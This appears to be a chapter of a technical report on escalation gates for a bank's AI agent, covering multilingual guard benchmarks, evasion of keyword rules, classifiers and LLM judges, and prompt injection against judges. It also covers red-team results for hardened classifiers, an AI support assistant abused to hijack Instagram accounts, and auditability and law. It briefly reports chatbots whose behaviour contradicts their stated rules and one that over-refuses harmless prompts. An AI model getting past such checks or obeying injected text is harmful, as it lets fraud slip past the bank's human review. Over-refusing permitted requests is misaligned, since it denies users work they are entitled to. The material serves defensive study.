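Tests written directly in each language avoid translation errors. In *BABELSAFE*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built one for 13 language settings, counting French and Canadian French separately. They used a language model to extract rules from 17 laws, drafts and official guidelines on AI, each in its original language, and then to write requests that break or respect those rules. Human annotators agreed with the labels about 82% of the time.

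The "seed" requests in the table are fairly direct. The "refined" ones hide the violation in professional or bureaucratic language with local detail, and their harmless counterparts mention the same risky subjects for a legitimate purpose. For the last column, Zhao and colleagues took the refined harmful requests and added text designed to fool a guard. Each pair of figures gives recall, then the false alarm rate. The first six rows show six of the 11 existing guards in the test, and the last row shows Zhao and colleagues' own model.

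| Guard | Seed requests | Refined requests | Recall under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation model | 1%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 46%, 46% | 47%, 45% | 44% |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 30%, 4% | 16%, 1% | 19% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 44%, 6% | 4%, 0% | 3% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 67%, 22% | 21%, 2% | 8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 94%, 27% | 72%, 0% | 43% |
| BabelGuard, 7B | 99%, 6% | 97%, 19% | 92% |

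The small Llama Guard 3 flags 46% of harmful requests, but it flags harmless ones equally often, so it does no better than chance at telling them apart. Most of the others raise few false alarms on refined requests because they flag few requests of any kind.

Suppose the seed figures held for the bank's 100,000 messages, of which 1,000 are sensitive. Llama Guard 4 would miss 700 sensitive messages and raise about 4,000 false alarms, while gpt-oss-safeguard would miss 60 and raise about 26,700. At $5 a review and $5,000 a miss, Llama Guard 4 would cost about $3.5 million and gpt-oss-safeguard about $440,000, provided the bank had enough reviewers for nearly 28,000 messages.

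However, the gap between the guards is weak evidence about the effect of language. Only gpt-oss-safeguard and BabelGuard received the relevant rule with each request. The others applied their usual categories, such as violence, while many of the rules concern matters such as skipping required human oversight of an AI system. A guard with no category for that would probably miss it in English too. Zhao and colleagues break down results by language for BabelGuard but not for the 11 guards. BabelGuard's F1 on refined requests is 0.92 in English and between 0.88 and 0.93 in the other languages. All the languages in the test are widely written, so we can't assume the spread would be as small with Hausa or Khmer.

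BabelGuard also had the advantage of training on separate examples of the same rules, whereas a bank's escalation policy would be new to it. When Zhao and colleagues left a tenth of the rules out of training for an earlier version, its recall on seed requests for those rules was 65%. Showing it the rule raised recall to 77% and cut false alarms from 16% to 9%. These results are a more realistic forecast for the bank than the 99% recall.

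The attack column shows PolyGuard-Qwen's recall falling from 21% to 8% and Llama Guard 4's rising slightly. This may be because Zhao and colleagues tuned the added text against a small relative of PolyGuard-Qwen. Text tuned against Llama Guard 4 might lower its recall too.

### When the guard flags the language itself

A guard can also wrongly flag harmless messages in other languages. In the training data for an early version of HaloGuard, only the harmful requests were translated, so nearly all the text in non-Latin scripts was harmful. The model learned to flag the script itself, and rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. The developers then added a translated harmless counterpart for each harmful request.

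This helped much more in some languages than in others. The figures below are for the smaller of the two released models, which has 0.8 billion parameters.

| Language group | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% |
| European and Hebrew | 16.2% | 1.0% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% |
| Arabic script | 22.9% | 2.0% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% |
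| Indian and Nepali | 68.5% | 5.8% |

The 4-billion-parameter model still flagged 60.7% of harmless requests in the Indian group and 52.6% in the Southeast Asian group, and it missed more harmful ones in both than the smaller model did. The cause is unclear. *HaloGuard 1.0* attributes the errors to sparse training data, saying that these two groups had the smallest shares of harmful examples. But by its own figures, harmful examples made up 28.7% of the Indian data and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian data, compared with only 25.4% of the Chinese, Japanese and Korean data, where the guard did far better.

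The breakdown leaves out the seven African languages in the training data. In a trial with one of them, Amharic, an LLM that was supposed to confirm that translations kept the original intent rejected 29 of 30, although manual review found them accurate. The developers switched the check off for such languages. The training instructions also required Hindi to be written in Devanagari rather than Latin letters, so the translated data was not supposed to include messages like "Mera card chori ho gaya".

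*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies and found the same shortage of tests for African languages. Most of the studies concern whether chatbots refuse harmful requests, but a few cover separate guards. One is LionGuard 2, a small classifier built for Singapore and trained partly on Singlish, the local mixture of English with other languages. It beat commercial moderation services across 17 test sets. Its developers found that adding carelessly translated training data made the classifier worse.

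### Why the same request fails in one language and not another

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate the causes. Despite the title, they measured whether chatbots refused harmful prompts, and tested no separate gates. Their method is still useful for a gate. They model the probability that chatbot *j* responds safely to prompt *i* in language *L* as

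*P* = σ(*α*ᵢ[(*θ*ⱼ + *δ*ⱼ_L_) − (*β*ᵢ + *γ*_L_ + *τ*ᵢ_L_)])

where σ is the function that turns any number into a probability. The first bracket is the chatbot's general safety, *θ*, plus an adjustment for how it does in that language, *δ*. The second is the prompt's difficulty in English, *β*, plus the general difficulty of the language, *γ*, plus any extra difficulty of that prompt in that language, *τ*. The factor *α* reflects how sharply the prompt separates safer chatbots from less safe ones.

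The difference between *γ* and *τ* matters for a gate because the fixes differ. If all sensitive Thai messages score somewhat too low, a lower threshold for Thai may be enough. If only certain Thai expressions score too low, the gate needs examples of those expressions.

Zhang and colleagues tested 61 configurations of chatbots from five companies in ten languages. Twenty-two configurations, including all 16 of xAI's Grok, failed most often in English. But individual prompts were more often unusually difficult in Javanese (44% of prompts) and Swahili (34%), the languages with the least training text, than in the other seven (17% to 27%).

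Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in *τ*, but a few bad translations caused large errors. In one, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car", which no guard should flag. Although the dataset's creators had described the translations as native, native speakers rated 40 of 945 translated prompts as poor or unintelligible. They also looked at 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme *τ* values, and in 12 they found a concept foreign to the culture or a phrase that sounded less threatening there. A bank that translates its English test messages should therefore have native speakers check the translations or, better, write new messages.

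### What the remedies cost

A keyword list written by native speakers needs little computing power, and reviewers can see which word set it off. However, *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (2020) calls such lists laborious and costly to create, partly because abusive messages are rare. Examples are even scarcer in a language few customers use. If 2% of the bank's 100,000 messages are in Polish and 1% of those are sensitive, whoever writes the Polish list has 20 real examples to learn from. Ready-made lists rarely fit. *Addressing Hate Speech with Data Science* (2021) mentions one, Hatebase, that covered 95 languages at the time, but it lists hate speech terms and wouldn't help with messages about stolen cards.

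Translating each message into English first removes the inflections and different scripts, and lets the bank maintain a single gate. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study by Meta and two universities, compared this with classifying the original text when detecting toxic messages in 17 languages. Translating and then using an English classifier worked better in 13 of the 16 languages where the alternative was a classifier that hadn't been trained on similar data, but in only three of the seven where the alternative had been. The gains were smaller for languages with less text online and for poorer translations, so translation helps least in the languages where the bank is most likely to need it.

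LLM translators sometimes refused to translate toxic text. If the gate receives the refusal instead of the message, it will probably detect nothing sensitive, so the bank should treat a failed translation as a reason to escalate. Translation also does not fix the English gate's weaknesses. For example, "Ktoś płaci moją kartą" becomes "Someone is paying with my card", which the bank's English keywords also miss.

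A multilingual LLM judge needs no keyword lists or separate translation step, but it can be slow. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, gpt-oss-safeguard averaged 13.3 seconds per text, compared with 1.5 seconds for BabelGuard and 0.28 for Llama Guard 4 on the same chip. In *Translate, then Detect*, judges also did worse than trained classifiers, especially in languages with little text online. Newer models may have narrowed that gap, but the bank would have to test this in each language. Testing ten languages with about 300 sensitive messages each would take 3,000 messages, ideally written by native speakers.

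Until the gate has passed such a test in a language, the bank can send every message in that language to a person. This is often cheaper than using the gate. Suppose 2,000 messages are in Hindi and 20 of them are sensitive. Reviewing all of them costs $10,000. With the smaller HaloGuard's error rates for Indian languages, the gate would send about 1,375 messages to reviewers, at a cost of about $6,900, and miss an average of 1.2 sensitive messages, at a cost of $5,800. The total is $12,700. If a reviewer who reads Hindi costs $10 per message instead of $5, the two options cost about the same.

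The calculation leaves out how long customers would wait. Those who write in Hindi would get no instant answers, even to simple questions, and at night they might get no answer until morning. The bank also has to recognise unsupported languages, which is difficult when a message is short, mixes languages or uses Latin letters for Hindi. A language detector could easily label "Mera card chori ho gaya, please block kar do" as English. The safest default is to send a message to a person whenever the detector is unsure or finds more than one language, and to let the agent answer only in languages where the bank has tested its gate.

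## Can someone deliberately avoid being escalated?

Customers who misspell "stolen" or write in Polish want the bank to understand them, but other people would rather stay with the agent than be sent to a human. A fraudster may expect the agent to ask fewer awkward questions, and a person in distress may fear what a human would do with the information. Testers look for gaps in the gate as part of their job.

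### Who wants to stay with the agent

Fraudsters are drawn to agents that can do something valuable for them. In spring 2026, hackers used Meta's AI support assistant to reset the passwords of other people's Instagram accounts. Meta notified at least 20,225 people (Whittaker, 2026, *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*). It identified the flaw on May 31, more than six weeks after the date it gives for the start of the incident (Help Net Security, *Hackers used Meta’s AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts*). By then, instructions were circulating on Telegram (Krebs on Security, 2026), so people who lacked the skill to find the method could still use it.

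People in distress have different reasons for avoiding escalation. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 US adults with recent mental-health problems who had used a chatbot for emotional support. The most common reason for choosing AI over a person was not wanting to burden or worry anyone (62.4%), but 21.3% were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One respondent feared being hospitalized and leaving nobody to look after a husband with Alzheimer's.

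The survey also asked participants to rank six replies to a user who discloses suicidal thoughts, and 21.8% ranked immediate connection to a human first while 24.8% ranked it last. Varadarajan and colleagues then scored how strongly each person preferred crisis resources or a handover to continued conversation, on a scale from −3 to +3. The average was +1.30 among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year and +0.54 among those with such thoughts. People with two or more risk markers, the group it is most important for a gate to catch, averaged +0.07, which is almost no preference either way.

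Smaller studies describe the fear in more detail. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found that 33% of 53 people who had used AI in a mental-health crisis chose it because they feared human judgement, and that over half of the 53 had never tried a helpline. In *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support* (Ghosh, Tack and colleagues, 2026), 30 young adults with recent suicidal thoughts discussed what kept them from seeking help. Some feared that a professional would report them to the authorities or have them hospitalised against their will. One student held back from a university counsellor because they didn't know the state's reporting laws. *When the clinician becomes the manager* cites a study of therapy clients who had hidden their suicidal thoughts, in which 70% feared practical consequences, mainly involuntary hospitalisation, and nearly half said they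 would be more open if that threat were smaller.

These studies show that some people have a motive to avoid escalation, but none observed people wording messages to get past a gate. They suggest that a stricter gate could backfire with this group. Someone who learns that certain words lead to a call to the authorities can stop using those words, and then neither the gate nor the agent detects the risk. A service can reduce the motive by telling users in advance who will read an escalated message and what that person may do. Participants in the study by Ghosh and colleagues wanted automated tools to state any limits to confidentiality.

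Testers have more skill and patience than most users, but a fraudster with the same ability wouldn't report the flaws they found. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, describes how the security researcher Inti De Ceukelaire spent a few weekends testing customer-service chatbots. He earned over $50,000 in bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reports of security flaws, without running an automated scanner.

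### Where each kind of gate is weak

A keyword rule gives the same result on the same text every time. The user can often see the result, because either the agent answers or a person takes over. A patient user can therefore learn what the list covers by trial and error. Once a wording avoids escalation, it works for everyone until somebody edits the list. Users already miss the listed keywords without trying to, so avoiding them deliberately doesn't take much skill.

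Most trained classifiers, like keyword rules, give the same message the same result every time, so a wording that avoids escalation keeps working until the developers retrain the model or change the threshold. Such wordings are harder to find than with keyword rules because the score depends on the whole message and there is no word list to guess. They are also harder for the bank to find, because its staff can notice a word missing from a keyword list but can't tell what a classifier will miss by reading its 384 weights.

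An LLM judge has an additional weakness, because the message it judges can contain instructions to the judge. Developers usually mark the message as data and tell the model not to follow instructions in it. *Canary*, a gate from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, for text that an agent didn't write, uses this precaution only as a baseline. The warning is text in the same prompt as the message, so the model may ignore it, lose track of it in a long input, or give more weight to more recent or specific text in the message. In the BABELSAFE test, text built to fool guards also sharply lowered the recall of gpt-oss-safeguard, which reads a written policy.

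### A chatbot for Japanese export rules

*Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation* (Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi, 2026) is a small study that compares two learned filters on inputs altered to get past them. The filters refuse off-topic questions to stop people from using a chatbot about Japanese export controls as a free general-purpose LLM. To get past them, someone has to make an off-topic question look on-topic. The bank's gate has a similar problem when a sensitive message looks routine.

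Both filters used only 86 on-topic and 86 off-topic questions for training, and both worked on embeddings. The first was a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that places a flat boundary between two groups so that the nearest examples on either side are as far from it as possible. The second averaged the vectors of the 86 on-topic questions into a single central vector, *C*. It then measured the cosine similarity between *C* and the vector *q* of each new question:

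*S* = (*q* · *C*) / (|*q*| |*C*|)

The filter refuses the question if *S* is below a threshold, which Rzepka and colleagues chose to maximize accuracy on the 172 training questions.

They tested the filters on 34 off-topic questions from the same source as the training data and 336 from another dataset. They altered every question at five strengths to make it look more on-topic. The table shows the share of the 336 questions that each filter correctly refused, first with the lightest alteration and then with the heaviest.

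| Embedding model | SVM | Similarity filter |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT (Japanese and English) | 89%, 57% | 78%, 20% |
| Japanese BERT | 96%, 64% | 71%, 58% |
| Multilingual E5 | 98%, 68% | 55%, 9% |
| BGE-M3 | 97%, 70% | 71%, 29% |
| BGE Gemma 2 | 98%, 51% | 99%, 100% |

With the strongest embedding model, BGE Gemma 2, the SVM let through almost half of the most heavily altered questions, while the similarity filter refused them all. The pattern was the same on the smaller test set, where the SVM's refusal rate fell from 97% to 59% and the similarity filter's stayed at 100%. But with the other four models, the SVM did better in every comparison except the two heaviest alterations with Japanese BERT on the 34 questions.

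Rzepka and colleagues attribute the similarity filter's success to the on-topic questions being tightly grouped, so that any added text, even related text, moves a question away from the centre. But this can't be true of embedding models in general, because with the other four models the filter accepted more questions after the heaviest alteration than after the lightest.

The study also doesn't report how many on-topic questions the filters wrongly refused, and a filter that refused everything would score 100% in every column. If added text does push a question away from the centre, the filters may also wrongly refuse long or untidy on-topic questions. The study gives no result for unaltered off-topic questions in Japanese, so the effect of the lightest alteration is unknown. The alterations were random, whereas a person who could see which ones worked would choose more effective ones.

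A bank could use a similarity filter to let the agent answer only messages close to known routine questions, and send everything else to a person. An evader would then have to write a message that looks routine, not just avoid what the bank had listed as suspicious. This wouldn't stop fraudulent requests with routine wording, such as a thief's request for a password reset, which can be identical to the account owner's.

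### Making evasion harder

The easiest defence is to normalise the text before it reaches any gate. Software converts different encodings of the same letter into a standard form, so a pattern written for one matches them all. Removing accents as well catches more variants but can turn one word into another. In Polish, for example, *sąd* (court) becomes *sad* (orchard). The bank can run its gate on both versions and escalate the message if either triggers it. Normalising changes characters but not wording, so it only helps against people who disguise their spelling.

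Some text tries to instruct the LLM that reads it, so Canary limits what that LLM can do. Its standard setup uses three LLM detectors that have no tools and may return only "harmful" or "harmless". An ordinary program counts the votes, letting the text through if two are "harmless" and blocking it if two are "harmful". The program also blocks the text if the answers are missing, malformed or inconclusive. A service can then send the blocked text to a person.

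GitHub Next tested Canary on 400 changes to software packages and 190 conversations. Half of the 590 inputs were harmful. The harmful conversations contained an attempt to manipulate the model, and the harmless ones were copies with that attempt removed, so the detectors couldn't succeed just by recognising the topic.

| Setup | Harmful inputs missed (of 295) | False alarms (of 295) |
|---|---|---|
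| One premium model | 3 | 0 |
| Best three cheaper models | 4 | 0 |
| Three models, lower cost | 4 | 3 |

The first two setups differ by one miss, which is far too small a difference to rank them. Four misses in 295 is 1.4%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.4% to 3.4%. The inputs weren't customer messages. The test also didn't compare restricted detectors with unrestricted ones, so it can't show how much the restriction helped.

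The restriction mainly limits the damage from a successful manipulation. A detector without tools can't be manipulated into issuing a refund, but it can still be manipulated into returning "harmless", which lets the sender avoid escalation. The voting makes this harder, because the message has to mislead two models from different companies. GitHub Next doesn't claim that Canary eliminates the problem.

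Using gates that rely on different evidence provides further protection. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, combines a classifier that reads the conversation with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity as it processes the text. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that each detects things the other misses, and that attackers find internal activity much harder to manipulate than the model's final output. A bank that rents its model usually can't see this activity, but it can still combine a text gate with checks on account data, which a customer can't change by rewording a message.

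Limiting repeated attempts makes it harder to find a wording that avoids escalation by trial and error. Suppose each new wording has a 1% chance of avoiding escalation, independently of the others. Someone with five attempts succeeds about 5% of the time, and someone with 300 succeeds about 95% of the time. People who learn from their failures will do better than this. Limits on each account don't stop people who have many accounts or who copy a method from Telegram.

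When a user reaches the limit, the bank should send the conversation to a person instead of locking the user out. That person can then review a fraudster who was trying to avoid escalation, or help someone in distress who was struggling to find the right words.

### How well hardened classifiers hold

Anthropic has published the most detailed results for classifiers under sustained attack, using classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that withstood thousands of hours of attempts to find one method that worked across many harmful requests, but it refused too many harmless ones. An updated version reduced the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%, while raising the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points and using 23.7% more computing power. Participants in a public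 challenge with bounties found one general method that defeated it.

Further testing revealed two broad weaknesses. They arose partly because one classifier checked only the user's message and another checked only the reply. Anthropic replaced both classifiers with one that checks the whole exchange, which more than halved successful attacks by human testers but required 50% more compute. A lightweight probe now screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to the stronger classifiers, which reduces the extra compute to about 1%.

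Testers made 198,000 attempts to get past the new system over more than 1,700 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability but no general method. In a month of real traffic, the system refused 0.05% of harmless requests. At that rate, the bank would get about 50 false alarms per 100,000 harmless messages.

One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is not a miss rate, because a single vulnerability may let through many messages once people know about it. It is still strong evidence that a well-funded team can make a classifier very hard to evade on a narrow subject. The bank would find this harder, partly because of money and partly because Anthropic's classifiers can also check the agent's reply, while a gate runs before the agent has replied.

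The improvement between versions came from a new design as well as new training, so it doesn't show what retraining alone would achieve. Rzepka and colleagues propose training their SVM on altered questions but haven't tested this. Retraining also depends on finding the failures. A successful evader's messages don't reach the escalation queue, so the bank has to look for these failures in fraud reports, complaints and samples of what the agent handled.

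### Can anyone talk a rule round?

People who favour rule gates often say that nobody can persuade a rule, as the freeCodeCamp engineer does when arguing against a model-based router. This is true of the matching step. A program that compares a form amount with $1,000 doesn't follow instructions in a message, so no wording can make it treat $4,000 as the smaller amount.

Someone can evade a keyword rule by avoiding its keywords. If "stolen" is on the list and the message describes the theft some other way, the program correctly finds no match and the message goes to the agent instead of a human. If the rules check only a model's tags, as in the freeCodeCamp agent, an evader can word the message so that the model tags it wrongly.

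The Instagram case shows why a check has to be in the right place. In the breach notice that Whittaker quotes, Meta says the AI tool "functioned as intended" and blames a bug in a separate code path. The system didn't verify that the email address in a reset request matched the one on the account. An exact comparison would have stopped those requests however the hackers worded them. The bank's $1,000 rule would fail in the same way if its agent could issue a refund without a dispute form.

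## Can a decision be explained and reproduced afterwards?

Suppose a customer writes "someone else is spending my money", the agent replies with advice on budgeting, and a thief empties the account. The bank now has to find out why no person saw the message. People call a gate "auditable" if it helps with such questions, but the word can mean four things:

- **Tracing:** the bank can find out what produced a particular verdict.
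- **Repeating:** the same message gets the same verdict again.
- **Predicting:** staff can tell in advance what the gate will do with a new message.
- **Justifying:** the bank can show that the policy sends the right messages to people.

| | Rule gate | Trained classifier | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing | Exact | Exact for simple word counts, approximate for neural networks | Uncertain, because the written reason may not be the real one |
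| Repeating | Exact, if the bank keeps old versions | Nearly exact, if the bank keeps old versions | Needs a fixed model and special serving software |
| Predicting | Easy with ten rules, hard with hundreds | Hard | Staff can read the policy but must test whether the judge follows it |
| Justifying | Needs labelled messages | Needs labelled messages | Needs labelled messages |

### What a rule's log leaves out

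A rule gate can write a log line such as "escalated by rule theft-03, list version 41: 'stolen' within five words of 'card'". Anyone can check this against the message. The bank can repeat the decision years later if it keeps version 41 and the code that prepares the text.

The log is less useful for messages that the gate passed. "Someone else is spending my money" matches no rule, so there is nothing to record. "Can't log in, stolen card" does match, but the negation check cancels the match, and a gate that logs only escalations does not record this. The bank should log cancelled matches too, because they are an obvious place to look for misses.

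A gate that stops at the first match can also produce a misleading log. If it checks for spam first, it may record a clumsily written theft report as spam, and a reviewer may leave that report until last. If the rules use a model's tags, as in the freeCodeCamp agent, the log shows which tag caused the verdict but not why the model assigned it.

The list's verdicts get harder to predict as it grows. Twenty yes-or-no conditions allow about a million combinations, and several hundred patterns with exceptions allow far more than anyone can check, so an edit can change verdicts that its author never considered. The bank can guard against this by running the old and new lists on last month's messages and reading every message whose verdict changed.

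### Explaining a classifier's score

With logistic regression on word counts, a reviewer can calculate exactly how each word affected the score. Suppose the constant is −5.0, "stolen" adds 3.2, "card" adds 1.1 and the other words add nothing. The total is −0.7, which converts to a score of 0.33, and "stolen" raised the score most.

A classifier built on an embedding model also adds up weighted numbers, but none of its 384 numbers stands for anything a person could name. Developers use attribution tools to estimate how much each word affected the score. A simple one removes each word in turn and scores the message again without it.

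Explaining a score by removing one word at a time can go badly wrong when two words carry the same information. In an invented example, a message containing both "stolen" and "theft" scores 0.97. It scores 0.95 without "stolen", 0.94 without "theft", and 0.08 without both. The tool would attribute 0.02 to "stolen" and 0.03 to "theft", although removing both lowers the score by 0.89.

The bank can still make some exact statements about such a gate. For example, it can add the word "stolen" to a message and rerun the gate to check whether the gate would have escalated that version.

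A decision is easier to reproduce than to explain. If the bank keeps the model's weights and threshold, it will get the same score again, apart from tiny rounding differences that matter only when the score is almost exactly at the threshold.

### Why an LLM judge can change its answer

An LLM judge sometimes gives different answers to the same prompt, even when its temperature is set to zero. Developers often use this setting, which should make the answers repeatable because the model always chooses the token with the highest score.

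Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces the main cause of nondeterminism to the way servers group requests. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so the bank's message may get slightly different token scores at noon and at midnight. If two tokens are almost tied, that difference can change which one the model outputs.

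The lab gave an open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

A judge that returns only a label is therefore much less exposed to this problem than one that first writes a few hundred tokens of reasoning. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that reasoning models are especially affected, because a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one prompt through a smaller model in five batch settings, and the output changed in one of them, at the 58th token. None of these results shows how often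 a gate's verdicts would change.

Fixing the random seed doesn't remove rounding differences, because a seed controls only the random choice between tokens, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains. Thinking Machines Lab changed the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affects it, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42.

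LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option in SGLang, a widely used program for running models. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) mentions another method, LLM-42, whose overhead depends on the share of requests that need repeatable answers, so a bank could use it for the gate alone. A bank can use these options if it runs its own model, but if it rents one, it has to rely on what the provider offers.

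### When the provider changes the model

A provider's model update can change far more verdicts than rounding does. If the bank requests a model by a general name, the provider can assign that name to a new version without the bank changing anything.

An update can alter a gate's decisions and may not change the number of escalations. A gate that catches 950 of 1,000 sensitive messages and raises 990 false alarms escalates 1,940 messages. If an update makes it miss 100 more sensitive messages and raise 100 more false alarms, the total is still 1,940, but recall falls from 95% to 85%.

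Pinning the model to a dated version prevents this until the provider retires that version. After that, the bank can't rerun old decisions. A bank that downloads an open model can keep the weights for as long as it likes.

The bank also needs to store everything in the judge's prompt: the policy, the message, any earlier conversation and the settings. It should keep the raw answer too, and the probability of each label if the model provides it. This record shows what the judge decided even if nobody can reproduce the decision.

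A regression test checks whether a new version behaves differently by comparing its verdicts with the old version's on the same labelled messages. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that such tests wrongly assume that the same prompt always gives the same output, so the bank should first run the old version twice. If those two runs differ on 5 of 1,000 messages, a difference of 6 after an update is no evidence that the model has changed. The bank should list messages that went from "escalate" to "pass" separately, because overall accuracy can stay the same while recall falls.

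### When the written reason is not the cause

Many LLM judges can write a reason for their verdict. A language model writes its text in order, so a reason that comes after the verdict can't have caused it, even though the reason looks like the log line of a rule gate.

Nemotron's accuracy changed when it wrote an explanation before its verdict, which suggests that the explanation can influence the verdict. But the model can still use the whole message when it chooses the label, so the label may depend on something the explanation leaves out. For example, a judge might pass "Mera card chori ho gaya" with the reason "general question about cards", when the real cause is that it handles Hindi in Latin letters poorly.

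The bank can test a judge's stated reason by changing the fact it mentions. If a judge escalates a message "because the customer reports a theft", the bank can remove the mention of the theft and run the judge again on the otherwise unchanged message. If the verdict stays the same, the reason was at best incomplete. If it changes, the theft mattered, but other things may have too.

### Do models follow the rules they state?

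Asking a model to describe its policy is no more reliable. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) compared the safety rules four chatbots stated with how they behaved. For each of 45 kinds of harmful request, each chatbot answered five questions about when it would refuse. Another model sorted the answers into four types: always refuse, refuse except under stated conditions, refuse depending partly on how the request is framed, and too vague to test. The chatbots then received test prompts in new conversations, and a program calculated how often their behaviour matched the stated rules.

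| Model | "Always refuse" rules, out of 45 | Rules too vague to test | Match score (1 is perfect) | Harmful prompts refused: original, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 0 | 0.545 | 67%, 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 | 0 | 0.294 | 66%, 14% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36 | 0 | 0.245 | 56%, 19% |
| o4-mini | 20 | 13 | 0.800 | 94%, 75% |

In one clear contradiction, DeepSeek stated that it would always refuse requests for religious proselytizing, then complied with all ten in the test. One was for a Facebook post promoting Hinduism, which most people would consider harmless, so the stated rule is probably at fault, not the behaviour.

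The match score is less informative than it looks. All 14,072 mismatches came from one set of harmful prompts, for which the program always expected a refusal, whichever type of rule the chatbot had stated. A chatbot that refused everything would therefore have matched perfectly on that set. o4-mini had the best score, but it also refused 100% of the prompts in a test set of harmless requests that sound alarming.

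The refusal rates may be too low for the altered prompts, which include misspellings and other languages. The first check for refusals looks for 48 phrases, and the published examples are all in English, so a long refusal in Chinese could count as compliance.

The study gives the bank good reason not to treat a model's account of its own rules as documentation, although it tested chatbots without a written policy and an LLM judge has one in its prompt. The four models stated the same type of rule for only 5 of the 45 categories, so replacing the judge model may change decisions on cases that the bank's policy doesn't mention.

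The bank can run a more useful version of this test on any gate. Staff read the rules, the written policy or a description of the classifier, then predict the gate's decision on each of 100 new messages. The share they get right measures how predictable the gate is.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act and its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) both bear on automated decisions, and California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots.

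| Law | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Limits on significant decisions made only by automated means | 25 May 2018 |
| SB 243 | Keep and publish a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts | 1 January 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Explain certain decisions based on high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 |
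| SB 243 | Report crisis referrals to the state each year | 1 July 2027 |
| AI Act, Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 | Logging and human oversight for high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

The duties in the last row cover two groups of systems. The first group is systems for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. The duties were originally due to apply to them from 2 August 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed that date to 2 December 2027. The second group is AI in certain regulated products, for which the regulation moved the start from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by the new dates are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. Sorting ordinary support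 messages isn't on the Annex III list, so the bank's gate is probably not high-risk, but a gate that decides which patients need emergency care could be.

According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk systems must record events automatically so that operators can identify risks and monitor the system. The page lists required log entries only for remote biometric identification. Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months.

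The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Deployers must also monitor the system, assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee it, and inform the people it makes decisions about. Banks keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires. Technical standards could make these duties more concrete, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

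Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on an Annex III system significantly affects them. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the explanation must cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This is less than a full account of the model's calculations. The 2026 changes postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, but not Article 86 itself, so it is unclear how much people can use the right before December 2027.

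Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract, but the person can then ask for human intervention and contest the decision. Sending a message to an agent rarely has such effects in itself. But if the agent then refuses a refund, that decision may be significant, and no person took part in it, partly because of how the gate routed the message.

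The GDPR also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a credit-scoring case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, that handing over a complex formula is not enough. The court suggested that explaining how different personal data would have changed the result may be enough, and a bank can work that out for any gate it can rerun.

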